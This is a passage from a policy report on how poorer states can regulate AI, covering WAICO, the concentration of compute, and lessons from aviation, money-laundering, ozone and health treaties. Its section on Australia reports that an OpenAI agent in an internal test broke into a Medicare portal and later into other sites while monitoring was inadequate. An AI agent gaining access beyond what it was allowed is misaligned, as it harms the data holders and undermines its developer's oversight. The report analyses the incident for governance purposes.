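The three abilities support one another. Testers need access to a model, and people who have trained a small model will probably understand better why a large one fails. But a donor who pays for chatbot licences does not create a regulator, so readers can learn little from a budget for "AI capacity" unless it lists the three separately.

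### A minimal regulator for one imported system

A government needs far less to handle one imported system than to supervise a whole industry. Suppose fraudsters in Cambodia use a foreign chatbot to write messages in Khmer. The table shows how the professions and tools that Bąk and colleagues name would apply to this case. It also adds the legal powers a regulator would need to act on a foreign company.

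| What the regulator needs | Use in the fraud case | Could an international body supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over foreign providers | Demand information, order a fix, suspend the service or impose a fine | No, though it could draft a model law |
| A contact at the developer who has to reply | Receive the order and answer questions | Partly, if several countries share a regional office |
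| Access to the model and its safety reports | Repeat the requests that fraudsters are likely to make | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Testers and native speakers | Find out whether safeguards fail in Khmer | The testers, but rarely the speakers |
| An incident desk | Collect reports from banks, police and victims, and keep the evidence | No, though it could supply the software |
| A response plan | Warn the public and have banks delay suspicious transfers | No |
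| Courts and auditors | Review the regulator's order and decide on compensation | Partly, by sending expert witnesses |
| Contract terms for public purchases | Let the state test a system before paying and require notice before a cutoff | Partly, by drafting standard clauses |

On the first day, two banks send similar messages to the incident desk, which saves them and asks the police for others. The testers then ask the chatbot to write such messages 50 times in English and 50 times in Khmer. If it refuses 45 times in English but only 20 times in Khmer, the regulator can send the developer this result with a deadline for fixing the fault. Meanwhile, the banks delay suspicious transfers, which protects pensioners even if the developer never replies.

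Local measures matter because the regulator may be unable to prove which model wrote the messages. If the fraudsters downloaded a model with public weights and ran it themselves, there may be no service to suspend. A developer that earns little in Cambodia might also leave the country rather than make an expensive change.

A team of eight might be enough for one system: two lawyers, two testers, two incident officers, a procurement specialist and a manager. The number would depend on the country and the system, but this team would be more than twice the size of the three-person AI office in the earlier example. It would have to repeat its tests whenever the developer changed the model, so a single training course or a one-year grant would not sustain it.

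### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China presents the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an answer to these needs. It proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, partly to narrow the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), they include ten African and 12 Asian states. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti lists all 29, including Brazil, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa.

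Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. By 12 August China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states, Anna Sytnik (2026) writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik belongs to an expert council on Russia's role in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Seven of the 11 BRICS members signed, but India did not, nor did any G7 or EU country. Bangladesh chose to be an observer.

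The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and names no third state that has ratified, so the agreement's entry into force is unconfirmed.

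#### What members must do

WAICO members have few obligations. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, describes the agreement article by article. Members must pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries. They can leave with at least a year's notice but still owe any unpaid dues.

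WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include helping members build capacity, matching those that need AI with those that can supply it, and coordinating members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It can also encourage joint research and open-source projects. Magliveras mentions no duty to test models, license developers, admit inspectors or report incidents. He thinks WAICO could issue binding rules without a new treaty, but the functions he lists cover only aligning and coordinating what governments do.

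Each member has one vote in WAICO's Council. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. At least two thirds of all members must attend. If WAICO had 38 members and the minimum of 26 came, 18 votes could pass a decision. If WAICO starts with three members, two could hold a meeting. Magliveras warns that one of them could then pass a decision, but this could happen only if the other abstained, because one vote is less than two thirds of two.

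#### How supporters and critics see it

Supporters stress that WAICO is open to every state. Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining reflected the country's commitment to AI and strengthened its digital partnerships. These reasons concern using and building AI more than regulating it.

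Sytnik sees a practical reason for creating WAICO alongside the UN. The UN brings 193 states together to discuss principles, but it does not distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO could arrange joint projects and training, and China has already promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Some members also hope WAICO will help them find customers. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, expects it to help promote Russian AI abroad, according to the news agency Interfax.

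Critics fear that WAICO will mainly extend Chinese influence. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. Sytnik notes that China already promotes its technical standards through contracts and aid programmes. She also finds few safeguards in WAICO's agreement, which provides for no permanent independent scientific body or compulsory arbitration and doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor can supply. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes, but members don't have to publish a register of them.

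Even if states had equal votes, a country that supplied most of the money and experts would still have influence over the others. A Cambodian regulator whose training and test tools came from China might hesitate to publish a fault in a Chinese model, and might be just as reluctant to criticise an American model if the United States had paid for the training and tools.

A weak state can reduce this dependence by accepting help from more than one side. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States and the United Kingdom. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. WAICO's agreement allows this, but Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that states joining both could lose their place in Pax Silica.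 If the United States carried out that threat, some governments would have to choose between chip supplies and Chinese training.

### Does AI aid reduce risk?

General aid for AI may speed up adoption without making anyone safer. Suppose a donor pays for chatbots in public offices, and the number of users rises from 100,000 to 1 million. If one user in 10,000 suffers serious harm each year, the number of victims rises from 10 to 100 a year. The regulator would have to cut the rate of harm by 90% to bring the number back to 10, but the donor has given it no money to do so. Aid for building AI could also endanger other countries, for example if a new data centre with poor security stored a frontier model's weights.

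Supporters of capacity-building can reply that AI spreads even without aid. Bąk and colleagues write that AI systems are reaching many countries in Asia and the Pacific faster than the institutions needed to evaluate them. If commercial sales would bring the million users anyway, refusing aid would only leave the regulator weaker. The count of victims also leaves out benefits such as faster diagnosis for patients far from a hospital.

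This reply is convincing for aid to regulators but much less so for free licences and chips, which may bring in people who would not otherwise have used AI. Donors could reduce the problem by spending part of every AI grant on local-language tests and an incident desk. They could also fund a small trial first, and wider use only after the system had passed those tests. The trial would give officials experience that would help them regulate the system later.

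Another objection is that "capacity first" could become an excuse for delay. If frontier developers faced no international rules until every country had a working regulator, people would remain exposed for years to faults that a developer might fix in a week. Bąk and colleagues do not ask for such a delay. They also want the UN Dialogue to set up a permanent group on catastrophic risks, with balanced regional membership and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Aid donors can put capacity-building first in their budgets while other governments negotiate rules for frontier developers. Those rules would still be necessary, because the Cambodian team could warn banks about a fraud but could not supervise how a company in California trains its next model.

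## Does a state with weak rules endanger the others?

A regulator in Cambodia cannot supervise AI training in California, but it is less clear whether weak rules in Cambodia put Californians at risk. If a dangerous AI system could come from any country, safety would be a weakest-link good, because a gap in the least regulated state would expose everyone. If such systems come only from the places where companies build frontier AI, strict rules in the United States and China would protect other countries even if their own laws were weak, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

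### Where companies train frontier models

The strongest evidence that the danger has few sources is the concentration of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75% of the compute of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

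These figures are only indirect evidence of where models are trained. Stanford HAI sorts models by the developer's nationality, but an American company may train a model in a data centre abroad. Companies can also rent supercomputers from another country.

A large share of compute doesn't guarantee a large lead either. The United States has five times as much compute as China by the panel's count, but Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026. The two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. A country can evidently get close to the frontier with far less compute than the leader has, at least if it has engineers and companies like China's.

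Even a small share of compute can become dangerous if the total keeps growing. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year and the other countries keep their 10%. After two years they would have compute equal to 40% of today's total, more than half of what the United States has now. If a dangerous system needed a fixed amount of compute, some of them might reach that amount without catching up with the leaders. For now, their 10% is divided among many countries, and few of them could gather enough chips for a frontier training run.

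### How soon released models catch up

Rules for frontier developers give only temporary protection if other companies soon publish the weights of similar models. Anyone can download such a model, train it further to weaken its safeguards, and run it in a country with no AI law. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that openly released models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

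The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model matching it. If a closed model that could find flaws in hospital software appeared on 1 January, an open model with the same skill might follow between May and August. A government that tested the closed model in January could tell hospitals what to repair before the open model appeared, but it could not keep the open model from criminals after that.

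The lag may be longer in practice than these estimates suggest. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so a high score may overstate what a model does for a real user. Two models are a small sample. The largest open models also need expensive chips, so a fraudster who downloads one may not be able to run it.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast defenders work. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November 2026 that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a software vulnerability after its detection. With AI they took about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Four months' notice helps a hospital that patches its software every week, but not a ministry with an old server that nobody maintains.

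Closed models also improve during the lag. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If an open model takes four months to match the best closed models, the newest closed models should by then have about 1.5 to 2 times its capacity. This gives defenders with access to those models an advantage, but it doesn't make the open model less dangerous to a country that has no defenders.

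Governments have the most control over a model before its developer publishes the weights, because no government can recall the copies afterward. Few countries produce models near the frontier, so a small number of governments could require developers to test these models before release.

### Do companies move to escape AI rules?

A state with weak rules could endanger others by attracting work that stricter states forbid. At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. But the evidence is limited, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a company moving frontier training abroad to avoid safety rules.

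The closest parallel is Chinese companies' rental of foreign data centres, but those companies wanted to get around American export controls, not safety rules. Australia's government is considering criminal penalties for AI companies. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that the threat of prison could discourage companies from building data centres there, but it names no company that has withdrawn. OpenAI has even said it would support a mandatory disclosure scheme in Australia, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

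AI companies may have stayed where they are because they had few binding rules to escape. Most frontier compute is in the United States, where federal rules are largely voluntary. The fact that companies haven't moved is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if Congress required a licence for every large training run.

Moving its headquarters would also not necessarily free a developer from regulation, because governments can regulate its data centres or its sales instead. Suppose a Californian developer moves its headquarters to a country with no AI law. If it still trains its models in Texas, American rules can apply to the data centre, and if it sells them in Europe, the EU AI Act applies to the sales. To escape both, it would need thousands of advanced chips in its new country and would have to give up its European customers. A criminal group or a secret government project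 would not need European customers, but it would still need the chips.

If a developer in a country with no AI law remotely rents chips in Texas, the United States can require the data centre's owner to check who the customer is and how much compute they use. If the chips are also in the unregulated country, there may be no such checks. A state with weak rules therefore becomes much more dangerous to others when it acquires large data centres.

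Weak rules in rich countries could endanger other states too. HeadTopics reports that Australia wants leading AI companies to build data centres there, especially for training and running frontier models, but its planned AI safety regulator does not yet exist. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that Burke and the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency have also raised concerns that foreign states could use local data centres for interference. If Donald Trump stops American companies from building data centres abroad, in line with his November 2026 statement, fewer countries will face this problem.

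Companies can also weaken rules without moving. If a government softens a bill because it fears losing a data centre, researchers have no relocation to count. The number of relocations therefore understates the pressure on governments, though nobody has shown how large that pressure is.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent researched public spending on medicines. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The table adds later events from other press reports.

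| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
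| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |
| Early October | An OpenAI executive answers questions from a parliamentary committee | More than 100 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a review | 144 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The company took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 29 to report it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it said it had spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, at 2.42 in the morning, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours.

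Australia had its own failures. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the intrusion. The portal was an old system, and the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns agencies that frontier AI makes weaknesses in such systems more dangerous. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review had found really good cybersecurity protections, but HeadTopics reports that the agency's security fell short of current best practice.

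The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But if the agent had reached patient records, patients could have waited just as long for a warning.

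In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests. Infobae reports that the company had since taken no more than 48 hours to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access. OpenAI could evidently give notice much faster than it had in the Medicare case, and it did so before Australia passed any new reporting law.

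It is uncertain whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics says that the agent did not break any current law, but the federal police's stated reason for not investigating was that nobody had formally reported a crime. ITPro points out that Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions. The difficult legal question is who is responsible when an agent does something its developer did not intend.

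In response, the Australian government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. It also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The recommendations only ask officials to consider an immediate reporting obligation and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although Infobae describes the obligation as coming. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

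### What a poorer state could have done

Few states have as much capacity as Australia. Its signals intelligence agency issued more than 4,400 cybersecurity warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but the government still learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

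The United States did no better. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the capital markets. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. A poor state that bought expensive monitoring equipment might still miss a similar intrusion.

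Some useful precautions are cheap. A government can take non-public files off old public websites. After the incident, Australia's minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. A government can also publish one emergency address for AI developers, have someone check it every day, and keep server records for at least a year. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the intrusion, so an agency that deleted its records after 60 days would have had no server records of the intrusion for foreign experts to examine.

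A poorer state would still have had to take much of OpenAI's account on trust. It might have lacked the staff to check whether the agent had reached patient records, and it could not have made the company hand over its test records. Albanese could complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Marles had met Altman about a week before the company sent its email. The leader of a country with a small market would probably find it harder to get Altman's attention.

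It would also not be enough for a poorer state to copy Australia's planned penalties. Suppose a state fines companies $50 million for hiding an incident and has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden one. Hiding an incident then costs a company $10 million on average. If reporting it would cost $3 million in repairs and bad publicity, the company does better to report. But if the state has only a 2% chance of discovery, hiding the incident costs $1 million on average, and the company does better to hide it.

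The poorer state could try to reduce what companies lose by reporting incidents. HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. That would not be enough in this example, because the $3 million comes from repairs and publicity. Confidential reporting could reduce the cost of publicity, but it would leave the public uninformed. Independent researchers abroad could also help, since a company has less reason to hide an incident if it expects a group like Transluce to find it.

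Even Australia may not have enough specialists for its plans. It would need people to test models and investigate incidents, and the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" A poorer government would have to compete with Australia for the same specialists.

### Which states matter for each risk

The risk from training frontier systems depends far more on a few states than on the rest. The Medicare intrusion came from an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so rules on products sold in Australia might not have prevented it, but American rules on internal testing could have. The voluntary White House accord does little to fill that gap because, as Görgen notes, no public authority will receive the auditors' reports. A country with no AI law and no large data centre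 adds almost nothing to this risk, so chip deliveries are a better warning sign than the number of AI laws.

People can misuse released models from almost anywhere. A gang can download a model in a country whose police ignore online fraud and use it to rob pensioners in another. To stop this, police would need laws against fraud and hacking more than a special AI law. But the least regulated state does not determine the outcome alone, because banks in the victims' country can delay suspicious payments and hospitals can repair their software before an attack. Better enforcement in any of these countries therefore helps, even if one state does nothing.

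A state that fails to detect harm at home mainly endangers its own people, but it can also deprive others of a warning. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks after the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI discovered only in the review that followed the July attack. If Australia had noticed the intrusion in June and told OpenAI, the company might have tightened its tests in time to prevent the second attack, or it might have ignored the warning. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had told managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. According to the report, the managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

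## How other treaties dealt with states that could not comply

A country that hosts a data centre or fails to notice an intrusion can put others at risk, so other governments have a stake in whether it can meet its obligations. Earlier international rules on aviation, money laundering, the ozone layer and infectious disease all gave duties to states that could not carry them out at first. The four regimes differ in how they measure a state's capacity, what help they offer and what a state loses if it does not comply.

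### Aviation

A badly maintained airliner can crash in any country it flies to. The Chicago Convention of 1944 therefore requires each state to license and inspect its own airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards. Until the 1990s, governments mostly accepted each other's assurances that they met these standards. ICAO began auditing states in 1999, after accidents had risen.

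The *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' oversight of aviation safety. ICAO divides this oversight into eight elements, which range from an aviation law and trained staff to the surveillance of airlines and the correction of safety problems. Auditors work through a list of questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers, so a state with 600 satisfactory answers to 750 applicable questions scores 80%. Questions about building aircraft do not apply to a state that builds none, so a small state can earn full marks without an aircraft industry.

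Every question has the same weight, so a good average can hide one dangerous gap. ICAO therefore also publishes urgent deficiencies, which it calls "significant safety concerns". According to ICAO (2025), nine were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ATC News reported in *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) that Zimbabwe had cleared its concern by August 2026. Russia, which does not lack engineers or inspectors, received its concern in 2022 after it had put hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft on its own register to keep them flying under Western sanctions.

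Between 2014 and 2024, the average score of the 159 states that ICAO had reviewed under its current method rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. The table shows how much the gains varied between elements, for the world and for West and Central Africa.

| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% |
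| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 34.5% | 61.0% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 34.5% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

West and Central African states now score above the world average for their aviation laws, and their score for qualified staff has almost doubled. But they are still 21 points below the average for resolving the problems their inspectors find. Training helped them hire inspectors more than it helped them make airlines obey, which may require a minister to ground the national carrier.

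It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from the audits. When ICAO audited states again, 50 scores rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes the overall average gain of 4.94 points as a sign that audits work, but it has no comparison group of similar states that it did not audit. Fatal accidents have also fallen since 1999 despite growing traffic, and ICAO attributes part of that decline to better technology.

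The score is an uncertain guide to how safe a country's airlines are. New Zealand scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit, although ICAO found no significant safety issues there, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026). Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. The two results are not directly comparable, because New Zealand had a new audit, while ICAO's mission to Nigeria checked whether it had fixed the faults found in 2023. Nigeria's rise suggests that a government can close many gaps in under three years if it has a precise list of them.

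#### Bans on airlines

ICAO cannot stop anyone from flying, so the penalties come from rich states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 2 if its aviation authority does not oversee airlines to ICAO standards, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. When Costa Rica fell to Category 2 in 2019, its airlines could keep their existing US services but not add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This penalty affects only countries that want access to the American market. In 2013 the FAA removed countries from its list if their airlines had operated no US flights or shared services for four years and their authorities had little contact with the FAA.

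The EU is stricter. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, it can ban every airline from a country whose aviation authority fails in its duties. The list can include airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn travellers. In November 2026 it had 154 banned airlines, of which 126 came from 16 states with weak oversight, 12 of them African, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). Tanzania joined those states in June 2025, and 34 of its airlines are named, more than from any other country. The ban covers Tanzanian airlines even if they are careful, although the EU has made exceptions for two airlines from Angola.

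Passengers' reluctance to fly with listed airlines adds to the penalty. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8% of Europeans said they would still book a flight with a listed airline. The Commission also argues that countries improve their oversight to stay off the list. This is plausible but hard to check, because a country that improves in time never appears on it. For countries already on the list, the pressure can work slowly. Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off it in June 2026, after 20 years. The ban protected people in Europe throughout that time, whether or not Kyrgyz inspectors improved.

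#### Regional inspectors

A state that cannot afford enough aviation inspectors can delegate some of the work to a regional body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warns that the state remains responsible for safety and still needs staff who can work with that body and use its results.

ICAO has begun to assess the regional bodies too, so that governments know how far to trust them. The programme is voluntary, and the bodies pay for their assessments (ICAO, *USOAP Insight*, 2026). The first assessment under the revised programme, in October 2024, covered the East African Community's safety agency. Tanzania belongs to that agency, yet the EU banned all Tanzanian airlines eight months later, so membership of a regional body evidently does not replace a working national authority.

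ICAO's auditors also have limits. In 2025 ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985, and states postponed seven of its planned activities. Its audits increasingly depend on voluntary contributions and on experts lent by governments, including those of China and the United States. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six states, among them Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where inspectors may find it hardest to work.

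### Money laundering

Criminals can move money through whichever country has the weakest controls. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations to prevent this. For example, they call on countries to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to check who their customers are. The recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

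Assessors from other governments grade each country on whether its laws match the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and whether those laws produce results, such as convictions and seized assets. A country with serious gaps normally has a year to start closing them. If it does not make enough progress, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees on an action plan with it. The FATF also has a "black list", which includes North Korea, and asks governments to take countermeasures against some of the countries on it.

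Grey-listing does not formally restrict any payment. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that banks may react anyway, because they face more regulatory risk and the country could end up on the black list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used machine learning to separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of gross domestic product (GDP), which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion.

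The true effect could be larger than estimated. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that companies may pull back during the evaluation, before the listing, so comparing the months just before and after the listing could miss part of the loss. The effect could also be smaller, because a country with weak financial controls may have other problems that drive investors away, and a statistical method can adjust for these only if the data capture them.

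Fear of being listed can push a government to act before any money leaves the country. A La Trobe University study (2024) for the German development agency GIZ found that people had used predictions of economic harm to raise compliance. In some countries, businesses and civil society groups used the threat to press their own government. An official who wants a new law can therefore gain domestic allies who care much more about foreign investment than about money laundering.

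#### Rules on paper

The threat has led many countries to pass laws, but fewer have made them work. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that only 9% effectively prevented criminals from hiding behind companies.

For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries, and those in the United States did especially badly.

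This experiment is strong evidence against judging compliance by laws alone. It also shows the difference between capacity and will, since the United States could have enforced the rule more easily than a small island state. The FATF has never put the United States on its grey list. The threat of losing foreign investors is much less effective against the country that issues the world's main reserve currency.

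The FATF has tried to make its list easier on the poorest countries. In October 2024 it decided to focus on rich countries and those with large financial sectors. It will normally list one of the UN's least developed countries only if it poses a significant risk, and it gives such countries two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing. This lets a small economy where little money is laundered build up its staff without losing capital.

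### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. These include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and governments report these figures every year. Compliance is therefore judged by tonnage rather than by how well a country's regulator works.

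Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year had ten extra years to meet the limits. Later amendments tightened the schedule and required rich countries to end almost all use of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The delay did limited damage because poor countries used only small amounts of CFCs at the start. It also gave their manufacturers time to learn from the mistakes of companies that had already switched to substitutes.

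The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that did not join. Members could not trade with them in CFCs or in some goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, so they would lose suppliers and customers as more states joined. But India and China refused to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund to help pay for switching away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

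The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs that the treaty imposes. Suppose a refrigerator factory in Ghana needs $2 million of new equipment to replace CFCs, and the equipment saves it $500,000 in running costs. The fund would pay the remaining $1.5 million. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the projects, so the donors cannot decide alone what counts as an extra cost.

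According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, by 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, the fund had approved $4.49 billion and recipients had received $3.90 billion. Developing countries had phased out more than 756,000 tonnes of harmful chemicals with the fund's guidance. Countries that used large amounts of these chemicals received more than ten times as much money as those that used little. This makes sense because protection of the ozone layer is a summation good, meaning that it depends on the combined efforts of all countries.

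States can need money for a transition for a long time. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993 and $510 million for the next three years. In 2023, governments agreed on almost $1 billion, its largest budget so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The budget has grown partly because members have added new duties, especially to reduce hydrofluorocarbons. In July 2026, delegates discussed a first estimate for 2027–2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

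#### Compliance with the ozone rules

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and developing countries ended almost all reported use of CFCs by 2010. Russia, which did not count as a developing country, missed its 1996 deadline after the Soviet economy collapsed. The other members agreed on a new timetable, restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported aid to close its factories. Russia stopped making CFCs a few years later.

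The reported figures were not always accurate. In 2018, scientists who sampled the air found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. A second group traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again. China had the capacity and a legal duty to stop the factories, but outsiders could detect the problem only because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere.

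The Montreal Protocol also had advantages besides its funding and trade bans. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest of them expected to profit from the replacements. Rich countries also had much to gain. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even a large contribution to the Multilateral Fund was small compared with those benefits.

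### Infectious disease

A new virus can spread abroad before the first country it reaches notices it. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require states to be able to detect outbreaks, report them to the World Health Organization (WHO) and respond to them. This takes eight "core capacities", which include laws, laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. States had until June 2012, five years after the regulations took effect, to develop these capacities.

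Only 42 of 193 states declared that they had met the deadline, even though states assessed themselves. Another 118 received a two-year extension. In the Americas, 29 of 35 states needed one, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). No country in WHO's African region was ready. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Implementation of International Health Regulations (2005) in the WHO African Region* (2012) attributes this to too little money and staff, unpredictable funding and the loss of skilled health workers.

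Extensions did not solve these problems. A state that wanted two more years had to apply in writing and explain the "exceptional circumstances" that had delayed it, although most countries had missed the deadline. In 2014 only 64 countries reported meeting the minimum, according to WHO, and the World Health Assembly extended the deadline to 2016. Legge (2025) recounts that an expert committee criticised countries that were not making progress. But the committee had no penalty to propose and no fund like the one for the ozone layer.

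The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 showed how much harm the gaps could do. WHO then moved from self-assessment towards voluntary visits by outside experts, who score a country from 1 to 5 in each of 19 areas. Even so, *Failure of Core Capacities Under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal analysis from the Covid-19 period, found that about two thirds of states had not put the required measures in place.

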